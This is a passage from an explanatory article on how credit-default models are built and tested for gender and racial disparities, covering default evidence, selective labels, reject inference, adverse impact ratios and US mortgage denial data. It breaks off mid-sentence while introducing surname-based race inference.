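# Gender Gaps in Credit-Default Prediction and How Scoring Models Are Tested for Unequal Treatment

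## How lenders predict default and turn the prediction into a decision

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay a loan as agreed. Lenders fit the model to records of past loans, then use it to predict each new applicant's default risk. A credit score is the same estimate on another scale, usually one where a higher number means a safer borrower. Banks, card issuers and mortgage lenders use these estimates to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and what interest to charge.

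Because the models affect who can borrow, regulators and researchers test whether they treat women and men, or racial groups, differently. Different treatment can mean that a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men, or that a woman and a man with identical records get different decisions. Either can happen without the other, so a model can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

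### Lending to women before 1974

Before lenders used scoring models, a loan officer read each application and judged it from experience. In the United States, that judgment often went against women. *On the Basis of Sex*, Belback's short history from the US National Archives, describes lenders who asked women about their marital status and wanted a husband, father or brother to co-sign and so share legal responsibility for the debt. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), which examined complaints that a credit card had offered women lower limits, credit managers treated women this way because they assumed that women handled money badly, were unlikely to earn an income of their own, and would earn less once they had children.

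The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in *Yes, women had access to credit before 1974* that some women already had credit by then, and that the real contribution of the U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) was to let women sue. The institute is an advocacy group, but its point fits the other accounts, in which a woman might find a willing lender but had little recourse if one refused her. The act called for credit "without discrimination on the basis of sex or marital status". Two years later, Belback recounts, Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance.

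Scoring was already spreading, and it looked like a way to prevent this kind of judgment. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) is the fullest official account of the technique. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial systems in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers used scoring. A formula gives the same record the same score every time. It also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, whereas a loan officer might reject an applicant after finding a single weakness.

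The New York State Department of Financial Services says that lenders adopted scoring partly to remove human bias, but that early systems still used data tied to the old assumptions until the law barred sex and marital status as inputs. The Federal Reserve Board said only that scoring "may" reduce the influence of personal characteristics. Much of the data comparing scores with loan officers' judgment was proprietary, and the Board received little of it.

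### Building a scoring model

A model builder starts with past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. The builder takes the inputs from each borrower's record at one date, and the outcome from what happened over the following period, usually 18 to 24 months. The industry calls the loans that went well "goods" and the others "bads".

Model builders choose how late a loan must be to count as "bad". VantageScore (2022), a scoring company set up by the three national US credit bureaus, counts a consumer as bad if at least one debt is 90 or more days late. Many builders use the same threshold and, according to the Federal Reserve Board, may exclude loans that are only 30 or 60 days late as "indeterminate". Others use different thresholds. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide for lenders in developing markets, explains that a loan is commonly considered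 bad when it is late enough to be unprofitable, which depends on the product and the lender's costs. Two studies of default may therefore count different events, and a gap between women and men under one definition may not appear under another.

To build a model for its own study, the Federal Reserve Board took the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 30, 2003, obtained updated records for most of them as of the end of 2004, and checked who had fallen seriously behind in the 18 months between. The credit bureau supplied 312 ready-made summary variables, which model builders call characteristics. A finished model typically uses only eight to fifteen.

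Most characteristics describe how a person has handled earlier debts. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, told the Federal Reserve Board that payment history accounts for about 35% of the score's predictive accuracy and current indebtedness for about 30%. The length of the credit history accounts for 15%, and the types of credit in use and recent borrowing for about 10% each. A lender building its own model can add facts from the application form, such as the ratio of debt to income. US credit records do not state a person's sex or race, and the law prohibits using either in the model.

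The traditional model is a scorecard. Its builder first cuts each characteristic into ranges. Credit utilization, the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using, might become "below 50%", "50% to 90%" and "above 90%". A logistic regression then finds a weight for each range:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here *p* is the predicted default risk, each *x* is 1 if the applicant falls in a given range and 0 otherwise, and the *b*s are the weights that best fit the past loans. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default. If utilization above 90% has a weight of 0.69, it doubles the odds, so an applicant who would otherwise have a 5% risk (odds of 1 to 19) has a risk of about 9.5% (odds of 2 to 19). The builder then converts the weights into points, reversing the sign so that safer applicants score higher. An applicant's credit score is the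 sum of their points.

The weight on each characteristic depends on which others are in the model, because characteristics overlap. For example, someone who misses payments often has high balances too. The regression splits the weight for predicting default between the two, so dropping one changes the weight on the other.

Boosted trees are built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilization is above 70% and, if so, whether the oldest account is less than two years old. Boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. In a simple scorecard, high utilization lowers everyone's score by the same number of points, whereas in a tree its effect can depend on the rest of the applicant's record. This flexibility often improves prediction but makes a particular score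 harder to explain.

Logistic models and boosted trees both remain in use. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. It describes boosted trees as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark and logistic models as the reference for regulators and much of the industry. The best average results came from a newer family of neural networks, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Their developers train them in advance on large numbers of artificial data tables, and they need no refitting for each lender. Default rates ranged from 6.7% to 40% across the datasets, an indication of how much default risk varies with the loan and the borrowers.

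Banks have adopted new methods more slowly than researchers have. When European supervisors questioned 13 banks in 2025, those that used AI for scoring relied mainly on tree-based models. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), who report this in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalizing from so small a group. Most of the banks ran the new models alongside or in place of older tools, and none used generative AI to score applicants, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025).

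The builder checks a model on a hold-out sample, which is data not used to fit it. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. The AUC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the order of applicants, doubling everyone's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but make the model badly wrong about how many people default.

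Lenders see repayment only for the applicants they accepted, and no choice of method removes this gap in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that the gap distorts both the model and its test, since the hold-out sample also lacks the rejected applicants. A lender that once turned away most women without a co-signer would have few repayment records for such women, and so little basis for predicting how others like them would repay.

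The other gap is the thin file, a credit record with too few accounts or too short a history to predict default well. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board cited industry estimates that 35 million to 50 million Americans had a thin file or no file. Young adults, recent immigrants, and people who had recently divorced or lost a spouse were overrepresented among them. About 20% of people in the Board's own sample had no score. Most of those who had an account but no score could use the account without being legally liable for the debt. Couples often make this arrangement when one partner holds the credit card.

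### From predicted risk to a decision

A lender turns predictions into decisions by picking a cutoff and denying applicants whose predicted default risk is above it. There is no standard cutoff. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default. At a default risk of *p*, its expected profit is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. Riskier loans lose money on average, so this lender would set its cutoff at 10%. A lender that earns more on repaid loans or loses less on defaults can set a higher one.

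Some lenders instead set a target for the share of all their loans that go bad, then choose the cutoff score that meets it. Caire and Fernandez Vidal give a made-up example of 600 loans to women, scored from 0 to 100, and a lender that will accept 4% bad loans overall. The lender can approve every woman who scores above 20, because about 4% of the loans in that group go bad. But among those who score from 21 to 30, the lowest band it accepts, 8% go bad. A comparison of women's and men's loans can go wrong if it confuses the average risk of all approved borrowers with the risk of borrowers just above the cutoff.

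Lenders can also use predicted risk to set the interest rate and credit limit. The Federal Reserve Board describes rate sheets, which are grids that loan officers use to look up an interest rate based on the applicant's credit score and other factors, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The differences in risk between scores can be large. In Fair Isaac's figures, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with FICO scores below 520, compared with less than 1% among those with scores of 760 or above. An applicant can therefore be approved but get worse terms, which would not show up in a count of approvals.

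People still make many of these decisions. ECB Banking Supervision found that at the banks in the European workshops, AI models supported a human decision-maker except on small retail loans, where the banks sometimes automated the decision. When a person decides with a model's help, a gap between women and men could come from the model, the staff who read its output, or the cutoff.

### Legal terms, and "sex" and "gender"

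A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or race, that the law bars lenders from holding against an applicant. Morse and Pence (2020) point out in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* that the list varies by country. Lenders in continental Europe have had more freedom than American lenders to use such traits.

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender asks only women for a co-signer. It can also include using a stand-in for the characteristic. Morse and Pence give the example of an employer who screens out people with grey hair. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate business need. If a lender required ten years of credit in the applicant's own name and this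 excluded more women than men, the lender would have to show that the rule served such a need. These are textbook definitions and don't describe how far current law enforces each.

The statute and the regulators mostly use the term "sex". The Federal Reserve Board took data on borrowers' sex from Social Security records because credit files do not contain it. The New York State Department of Financial Services also uses "sex", and lists gender identity and expression separately as things a lender may not consider. Caire and Fernandez Vidal use "gender", but the data they analyze sort borrowers into women and men, much as the Board's do. In credit research, both terms usually refer to the same database field with two possible values, so researchers cannot use it to see how a model treats people whom neither value describes.

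### An invented lender

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Its model sorts them into three levels of predicted default risk, and at each level both women and men default at exactly the predicted rate. The lender's cutoff is a predicted default risk of 10%.

| Predicted default risk | Women | Men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 300 | Approve |
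| 8% | 200 | 500 | Approve |
| 20% | 400 | 200 | Deny |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Approved | 600 | 800 | |

A model that is accurate in this sense still can't identify which applicants will default. If the lender approved all 700 applicants at the 8% level, 56 of them would default. Across all 2,000 applicants, 204 would default, and the model's AUC, counting ties as half, is about 0.69. With a 10% cutoff, the lender approves everyone at the first two levels and no one at the third, for a total of 600 women and 800 men.

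## Whether women default less often than men

Women default less often than men in most markets researchers have studied, but the size of the gap varies widely. On US mortgages it is under one percentage point, while on one Lithuanian lending platform men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. A few studies find no gap, and one from the Federal Reserve finds more missed payments among women.

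Some of these figures are raw differences, which compare all women borrowers with all men. Others are differences after controls, which compare women and men with similar recorded characteristics, such as income or credit score. If women defaulted less only because they took smaller loans, the gap would disappear after controlling for loan size. Knowing a borrower's gender would then not improve the predictions of a lender that already knew the loan size.

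### Microfinance

People in microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, have long believed that women repay better than men. *Women and Repayment in Microfinance* (D'Espallier, Guérin and Mersland, 2011) collects the early evidence, most of it from single lenders or countries. At Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, 15.3% of male borrowers had repayment problems, compared with 1.3% of women. In Malawi, 92% of women paid on time, compared with 83% of men. Later studies in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the United States found no significant difference after controlling for other factors, such as the lending method or the services that came with the loan.

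Their own study covered 350 lenders in 70 countries between 1998 and 2008. It measured the share of each lender's loan portfolio that was at least 30 days overdue, a much milder event than the usual 90-day default. This share averaged 6%. After controls for the lender's size, typical loan and country, among other things, a lender with 10 percentage points more women among its clients had an overdue share about 0.5 points lower. Two other statistical methods put the difference at 0.8 and 0.9 points. The raw correlation between the share of women and the share overdue was only −0.02, so the result depends heavily on the controls.

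Because this comparison is between lenders, it can mislead about borrowers. Lenders that serve mostly women may also offer better-designed loans or pursue late payments harder. D'Espallier and colleagues found a stronger link among lenders supervised by banking authorities, and suggest that these lenders may use harsher collection methods, which women respond to more. If so, some of the gap reflects pressure on women rather than lower risk. Not every lender has a gap. At AB Bank Zambia, one of the cases in Caire and Fernandez Vidal's guide, the share of bad microloans was 3.5% for both women and men.

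### Online personal loans

In interviews for *Mindsets and Management* (2025), staff at financial technology companies that lend online consistently described women as better repayers, as people in microfinance tend to do. They were speaking from experience rather than citing measurements. One data scientist added that women at his company got smaller loans on average, which could affect repayment.

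*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examines 10,893 consumer loans made from 2014 to 2025 on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to other individuals. It uses the platform's own label for each loan's outcome, "fully paid" or "default". Men's raw default rate was about 1.7 times women's. The women were older, at 40 on average compared with 35 for the men, and older borrowers tend to default less often. But women defaulted less in almost every age group, and in every income bracket despite earning less overall.

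In a logistic regression on the 9,707 loans with complete data, men's odds of default were still 37% higher than women's after controlling for age, education, loan amount, the platform's credit rating and other factors. If a woman had a 6% chance of default, a man with the same recorded characteristics would have about an 8% chance. The platform had no data on partners' income or dependants, so differences between households may explain part of the remaining gap. The same article cites Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), who found that gender also predicted default on European car loans.

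Evidence from China is mixed. Chen, Huang and Ye found that women on Renrendai, a leading peer-to-peer platform, were less likely to default. In *Gender effect on the default risk in peer-to-peer lending markets*, Lin (2019) found no statistically significant difference on the country's largest platform after controlling for borrowers' characteristics. Lin's result is a reason not to assume that the Lithuanian figure applies elsewhere, though it does not show that the gap is zero.

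The newest large US study, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a financial technology platform made in 2019. As in the Lithuanian study, men defaulted more often than women. They also did so when compared with women paying the same annual percentage rate. Because the platform could not legally ask for applicants' gender, it estimated gender from first names. Random errors in these estimates would mix some men and women into the wrong groups, making the measured gap smaller than the true one.

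### Mortgages

The best-known US mortgage study is the Urban Institute's *Women Are Better than Men at Paying Their Mortgages* (2016), by Goodman, Zhu and Bai. It compares women and men who borrowed alone, and counts a loan as in default when it is 90 or more days late (De Vita, *Women, with Weaker Credit, Outdo Men*, 2016). The raw differences are small. NAWRB's summary of the report, *Women Are Better than Men at Paying their Mortgages*, gives default rates of 24.6% for women and 25.4% for men on loans from 2004 to 2007, before the housing crash, and 9.6% and 9.7% on loans from 2008 to 2010. In the credit bureau Experian's *Men vs. Women* (2016), 0.79% of women's mortgages were at least 60 days late, compared with 0.86% of men's.

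The Urban Institute's main claim is that women default less than comparable men. According to Swanson's *Urban Institute: Mortgage Lending Shortchanges Women*, the researchers used records of 13 million women and 17 million men, and compared borrowers with similar loan lengths, interest rates, FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house). White, African American and Hispanic women all defaulted less than their male counterparts.

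In De Vita's figures for 2011 to 2014, women's average FICO score was 741 and men's was 739, but women's average income was lower, at $70,200 compared with $97,700. Across the whole decade, women had borrowed a slightly smaller share of the house's value, which usually makes a mortgage safer. Press coverage often presented women as overcoming weaker credit, which is only partly right given these figures. When Knowledge at Wharton asked Zhu why women did better, she said the researchers did not know.

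*Changing Gender Norms through Financial Incentives* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines home loans from the State Bank of India. After controlling for age, loan size, interest rate, repayments relative to income and other factors, it found that loans with a woman as the main borrower were less likely to fall more than three months behind. The estimate was nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Few of these women were single, so the study mostly compares households in which a woman's name came first with households in which a man's did, whereas the Urban Institute compared people who borrowed alone.

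### Past delinquencies among single Americans

The clearest evidence in the other direction is the Federal Reserve's *Gender-Related Differences in Credit Use and Credit Scores* (2018), a note by Geng Li of the Board's staff. Li matched survey data to credit records for 3,931 single women and 3,776 single men aged 21 to 40. Among those aged 21 to 30, 29.3% of the women and 25.5% of the men had been delinquent at some point. Among those aged 31 to 40, the figures were 33.9% and 29.8%. After controls for age, education, race and income, single women were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have a past delinquency and 2.8 points more likely to have a bankruptcy on record.

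The women's credit scores were also about 18 points lower on a scale from 501 to 990, or 11 points lower after the same controls. The gap disappeared when Li controlled for the contents of the credit records instead, which is expected because the scores are calculated from those records.

Part of the conflict with the mortgage studies may come from what Li measured. A loan study asks whether a particular loan defaulted, while the Federal Reserve note asks whether a person had ever fallen behind on anything. In the older group, the median woman had 18 accounts on record and the median man had 14, so women had more chances to miss a payment. Suppose each of a man's 14 accounts has a 2% chance of ever becoming delinquent, and each of a woman's 18 accounts has a 1.8% chance. If the accounts are independent, the chance of at least one delinquency is

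$$1 - 0.98^{14} \approx 25\% \text{ for the man}, \qquad 1 - 0.982^{18} \approx 28\% \text{ for the woman.}$$

The woman is less likely to become delinquent on any one account but more likely to have a delinquency on record. The 2% and 1.8% figures are hypothetical, and Li's data do not show that this is the whole explanation.

The sample also leaves out married people and couples who live together, and does not separate people who never married from those who had divorced, which matters because divorce may hurt women's finances more than men's. Scores look much more alike in the wider population. The 2007 report by the Federal Reserve Board put 10.8% of women and 10.6% of men in the lowest tenth of scores.

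### Loans that lenders never made

Regulators have started to act on the evidence that women default less. In 2021 Mexico told banks to reduce the default probability they assume when setting aside reserves for loans to women, by 4% for personal loans and 3% for most mortgages, according to *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024). All such evidence is incomplete, because lenders can observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. The paper's data cover 686,277 applicants to a Mexican card issuer, but they show who defaulted, defined as being more than 60 days overdue, only among the 136,062 (about 20%) whom the issuer approved.

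Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, here default or repayment, and it is known only for applicants the lender approved. Of the 1,000 women and 1,000 men who applied to the invented lender in the previous section, 11.2% of the women and 9.2% of the men would default. Among those it approved, the rates would be 5.3% for women (32 of 600) and 6.5% for men (52 of 800). A researcher who had only the loan records would wrongly conclude that women are safer, because the lender denied the high-risk women and they don't appear in its records.

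That lender used the same cutoff for everyone. If it had denied women above a 5% predicted risk, it would have approved only the 400 safest women, and women's observed default rate would have dropped from 5.3% to 4% with no change in how any woman repays. Caire and Fernandez Vidal infer a stricter standard from a low default rate, but the 5.3% and 6.5% rates above arose under a single cutoff.

Some lenders appear to hold women to a stricter standard. Chioda and colleagues cite research from Chile by Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2022), in which loan requests from women were 18% less likely to succeed than equivalent requests from men, although women repaid at higher rates. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026) examined a bank in Peru that automatically approved small businesses above a certain score and left the rest to loan officers. Among the applicants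 left to loan officers, women were less likely to take out loans.

Controlling for recorded differences between borrowers does not fully correct for how lenders select them. For example, loan officers might approve most men with a middling score, but only those women who also make a strong impression in the interview. If that impression predicts repayment, approved women will default less than approved men with the same score, and researchers will not be able to tell why from the records. The problem is smaller where a computer makes every decision from recorded data, as on the platform that Coots and colleagues studied. Researchers can then compare approved men and women with similar records, but they still cannot see how people with riskier records would have repaid.

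The Indian home loans give some evidence of what happens when more women borrow. In December 2013 the State Bank of India cut the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points for loans with a woman as first applicant and first owner. The share of loans with a woman as main borrower rose by about a quarter, and Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in the gender gap in default. But the discount affected who applied and whose name went first on the form, so the results don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

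### Reject inference

Reject inference estimates how denied applicants would have repaid. The simplest method assumes they would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with the same score. This is reasonable if the lender's choices among people with the same score had nothing to do with risk, but too optimistic if loan officers noticed warning signs that are missing from the records. A model builder who suspects this can assume a higher default rate for denied applicants, for example twice that of approved ones.

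Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply with the same score. The lender approves 500 of the women, of whom 25 default (5%), and 800 of the men, of whom 48 default (6%). Any estimate of the default rate among all applicants depends on assumptions about the 500 women and 200 men the lender rejected.

| Assumed default rate of denied applicants | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|
| Same as approved applicants | 5.0% | 6.0% |
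| Twice the rate of approved applicants | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Three times the rate of approved applicants | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Same for women, twice the rate for men | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Women look safer in the first row and riskier in the second and third, although the repayment records are identical. The last row would fit a lender that denied women out of prejudice but denied men for sound reasons, because the denied women would then be no riskier than the approved ones. So to estimate the gender gap in default, a researcher must assume something about whether the lender discriminated, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out.

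A more elaborate method models approval and default together. It usually needs a factor that affects approval but not repayment, such as which loan officer read the file. It also relies on assumptions about how unrecorded influences on approval and default are related. Lenders' credit bureau records can instead show how denied applicants repaid other loans. This replaces guesses with data, but only for people who found credit elsewhere, perhaps on different terms.

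The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally deny, but this is expensive. With the profits and losses assumed in the previous section, each loan to someone with a 20% default risk loses $100 on average, so a test on 100 such people would cost the lender about $10,000. Some of them would also end up with a default on their record.

### The public datasets

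Lenders rarely share their records, so many papers on fairness in credit scoring use the same few public datasets, including German Credit, the Taiwan credit card data and Home Credit. All three record repayment only for people who got credit, so they have the selective labels problem too.

German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany in the 1970s, has no separate column for sex, only one that combines sex with marital status. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, went back to older German documentation and found that the widely used description of that column's codes was wrong. The 310 people whom researchers had taken to be the dataset's women combine single men with women who are or have been married. Another 92 people, listed as married or widowed men, are single women.

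A "gender gap" calculated from the usual codes therefore compares one mixed group with another. Correcting the labels does not fix this, because the data don't show which of the 310 people are men and which are women. Papers that use German Credit to test whether an algorithm can equalize outcomes between two groups may still be valid demonstrations of the algorithm, but their results about women and men are not usable.

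The Taiwan data have a proper sex column and cover 30,000 cardholders, but they date from 2005 and record only whether each person defaulted in the following month. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) still used them to train models, and reported accuracy of 76% to 78%. By its count, about 25% of the cardholders defaulted, so a model predicting no defaults would be right about 75% of the time. The trained models also relied heavily on the credit limit, which the bank had set. If the bank had been less generous to women, that past decision would become an input to the models.

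The Home Credit dataset, which an international consumer lender released for a prediction contest in 2018, is much larger, with about 300,000 loans with known outcomes. Researchers have used it to simulate lending with and without gender as an input. Its weakness is its unclear definition of default. The documentation says a borrower has payment difficulties if they were more than "X" days late on at least one of the first "Y" installments, but the company never disclosed X or Y. A gender gap in these data could therefore reflect serious defaults or payments that were a few days late.

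## Gaps in approval rates, and measuring them when gender is not recorded

A lender sees how applicants repay only if it approves them, but it knows its decision on everyone who applied. The simplest test for unequal treatment therefore compares approval rates for women and men, without using repayment records. The test does require knowing each applicant's gender, which US rules bar lenders from asking about for most kinds of credit.

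### Adverse impact ratio and standardized mean difference

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's:

$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{women's approval rate}}{\text{men's approval rate}}$$

The invented lender approved 600 of 1,000 women and 800 of 1,000 men, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Coots and colleagues report that this ratio is the most common way to assess whether an algorithm lends fairly.

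Auditors often compare the ratio with four fifths, or 0.80, a benchmark that comes from hiring. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978, generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender would fail this test. But the benchmark's standing in credit is uncertain. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that the Supreme Court has given no official guidance on how to measure adverse impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

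The benchmark can also miss large relative gaps in denial rates, and with few applicants a single decision can change the result. A lender that approves 98% of men and 96% of women has a ratio of 0.98 and passes, although it denies women twice as often. A lender that approves four of five men and three of five women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, but approving one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1.

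Moving the cutoff changes the ratio too, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. The women in the invented example are more likely than the men to be very safe and also more likely to be very risky, so either group can have the higher approval rate, depending on the cutoff.

| Cutoff (predicted default risk) | Women approved | Men approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 300 | 1.33 |
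| 10% | 600 | 800 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The standardized mean difference avoids this problem because it compares the scores themselves. *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a guide from the consultancy Charles River Associates, lists it among the usual tests, and Kumar and colleagues note that it has some precedent in credit.

$$\text{standardized mean difference} = \frac{\text{women's average score} - \text{men's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of all scores}}$$

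The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and dividing the gap between average scores by it lets an auditor compare models that use different scales. In the invented example, predicted default risk averages 11.2% for women and 9.2% for men, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The standardized mean difference is 2.0 / 6.6, or about 0.30, and does not depend on the lender's cutoff.

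An average can still mislead about most people in a group. *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2023) estimates that, among people who had applied for a mortgage without a co-applicant, men's total card limits were on average about $1,300 higher than women's. Most of that gap came from a minority of men with very high limits. At the median and below, women's limits were $100 to $300 higher than men's.

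### US mortgage applications

Mortgages are the main exception to the ban on asking applicants their race and sex. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to collect both, and regulators publish the records. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, released the newest data, which cover 4,782 lenders in 2025, but the most detailed breakdowns by group are for 2024.

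García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, examined mortgage applications from people buying a home to live in. They counted only applications that ended in a loan or a denial, so the approval rate is 100% minus the denial rate. The last column of the table compares each group's approval rate with that of White applicants.

| Group, 2024 | Denied, all | Denied, applying alone | Denied, with co-applicant | Adverse impact ratio, all |
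|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.1% | 14.1% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 27.2% | 27.8% | 25.4% | 0.83 |
| Hispanic | 21.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 0.90 |
| Asian | 10.1% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 1.02 |

Lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often as White applicants, yet the ratio of their approval rates, 0.83, is above the four-fifths threshold. Lenders also denied Black applicants with a co-applicant more often than White applicants without one, although a co-applicant usually helps because the lender can count a second income. Race is missing for about 15% of applications. When someone applies in person without stating their race, the lender may record it based on their appearance or surname, so some of the official labels are guesses.

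Between 2004 and 2024, the racial gap in mortgage denial rates narrowed in percentage points but widened as a ratio. The National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) covers mortgages for all purposes, including home improvement. Lenders denied 36.5% of Black applicants and 20.1% of White applicants in 2004, compared with 27.4% and 14.0% in 2024. The difference fell from 16.4 to 13.4 percentage points, but Black applicants went from 1.8 times as likely as White applicants to be denied to almost twice as likely.

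Figures by sex are scarcer, but the loan marketplace LendingTree calculated them from the 2024 records for people who applied without a co-borrower. Its *Sole Female Applicants 30% More Likely to Be Denied Mortgage* reports that lenders denied 15.7% of these women and 12.1% of these men. The ratio of the share of women not denied to the share of men not denied is 0.96, far above the four-fifths benchmark and much closer to 1 than the ratio for Black applicants.

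The gap in denial rates between women and men varies widely by state. In Louisiana, lenders denied 29.0% of women and 18.1% of men. In Alaska, Hawaii, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia, they denied men at slightly higher rates than women.

Income probably explains part of the national gap, because women who borrow alone earn less on average. García and Garriga found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points once an applicant's debt payments pass 50% of income, so a modest difference in pay can decide the outcome for an applicant near that threshold. LendingTree also doesn't separate race from sex. If Black applicants make up a larger share of the women applying alone than of the men, part of the gender gap comes from racial differences in approval rates.

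LendingTree's comparison of women and men excludes applications with a co-borrower, which made up about 45% of the applications it counted. Many of these come from couples with one woman and one man, who receive the same decision. Including them would narrow the gap between the two groups' denial rates without showing how lenders treat women who apply alone.

Denial rates from different sources are often not comparable, because researchers count different applications. García and Garriga's data for 2024 contain 526,000 denials and 2,965,000 loans, a denial rate of 15.1%. Adding the 674,000 applications that people withdrew and the 134,000 approvals they turned down would lower the rate to 12.2%. LendingTree counts both kinds, as well as incomplete applications.

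LendingTree's *Black Homebuyers 1.7 Times More Likely to Be Denied for Mortgages* gives a 2024 denial rate of 19.0% for Black applicants, while García and Garriga give 27.2%. The rate also depends on the type of loan. For 2023, *FFIEC publishes 2023 data on mortgage lending*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), gives a rate of 16.6% for Black applicants on conventional loans, which have no government guarantee. García and Garriga, who include government-backed loans, give 28.0%.

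*Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) tracks more than 37 million applications through four ways an application can end without a loan: the applicant leaves it incomplete, withdraws it, is denied, or turns down an approved loan. In the 2025 data, according to a press release from iEmergent, a mortgage data company, about 40% of applications from White borrowers and more than 50% of those from Black borrowers ended without a loan. Some applicants withdraw because they found a better offer, but others withdraw because they expect a denial, so comparing denials alone can miss part of the gap.

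### Other loans and other countries

Outside mortgages, the public usually learns about approval gaps only when a lender opens its records. Upstart, an online lender, did so under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The law firm Relman Colfax (2024), which monitored the company's model, found approval disparities for Black applicants but no quantitative evidence that any input was a close stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

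In *Check Your Bias!*, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly report on gender audits of Lendingkart in India, Aflore in Colombia and an unnamed Mexican bank. They expected to find bias in nearly any loan portfolio and were surprised to judge all three lenders "mostly fair". The biases they did find came up in additional analyses. These lenders chose to work with the auditors, so they may be fairer than most. The results differ from the research in Chile, where women fared worse than men who made equivalent requests.

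One test the guide recommends compares the average scores of approved women and approved men, then does the same for rejected applicants. Each comparison includes only people who received the same decision, so a lender could pass while approving far fewer women than men. An auditor would still need to compare approval rates.

### People who never apply

An approval rate leaves out everyone who decided not to apply. In *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, Richardson (2026) argues that Americans who see they can't afford current prices and interest rates increasingly stay out of the market, so the remaining applicants tend to be people who already have money. In LendingTree's data, about 1.5 men applied alone for every woman who did. Some of the women missing from the solo applicants applied with a partner, and others did not apply.

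Discouraging applicants can make a lender look fairer. Suppose 300 of the 400 high-risk women in the invented example do not apply because they expect a denial. The lender now approves 600 of 700 women, or 86%, and its adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.07, although no additional woman gets a loan. But a lender that advertises to women with weak credit records may approve more women and still have a lower ratio. An audit of the model alone would miss either effect. Relman Colfax, for example, did not examine Upstart's marketing.

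### Inferring race from surname and address

Kumar and colleagues trace the ban on asking about race or sex to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance if applicants can decline to answer, but few lenders do. One suggested reason is that they fear the answers would support bias claims against them. In 2003 the Federal Reserve Board considered lifting the ban and requiring lenders to collect some of this information. It decided against both changes, partly because lenders might use the information to discriminate.

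Researchers can sometimes get around the ban by linking loan records to another source. The Federal Reserve Board used Social Security records, and Blascak and Tranfaglia linked credit files to mortgage applications, which limited their sample to mortgage applicants. Most auditors have to infer race and gender from names and addresses.

The standard method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for the neighborhood. For a racial group *r*, a surname *s* and a neighborhood *g*,

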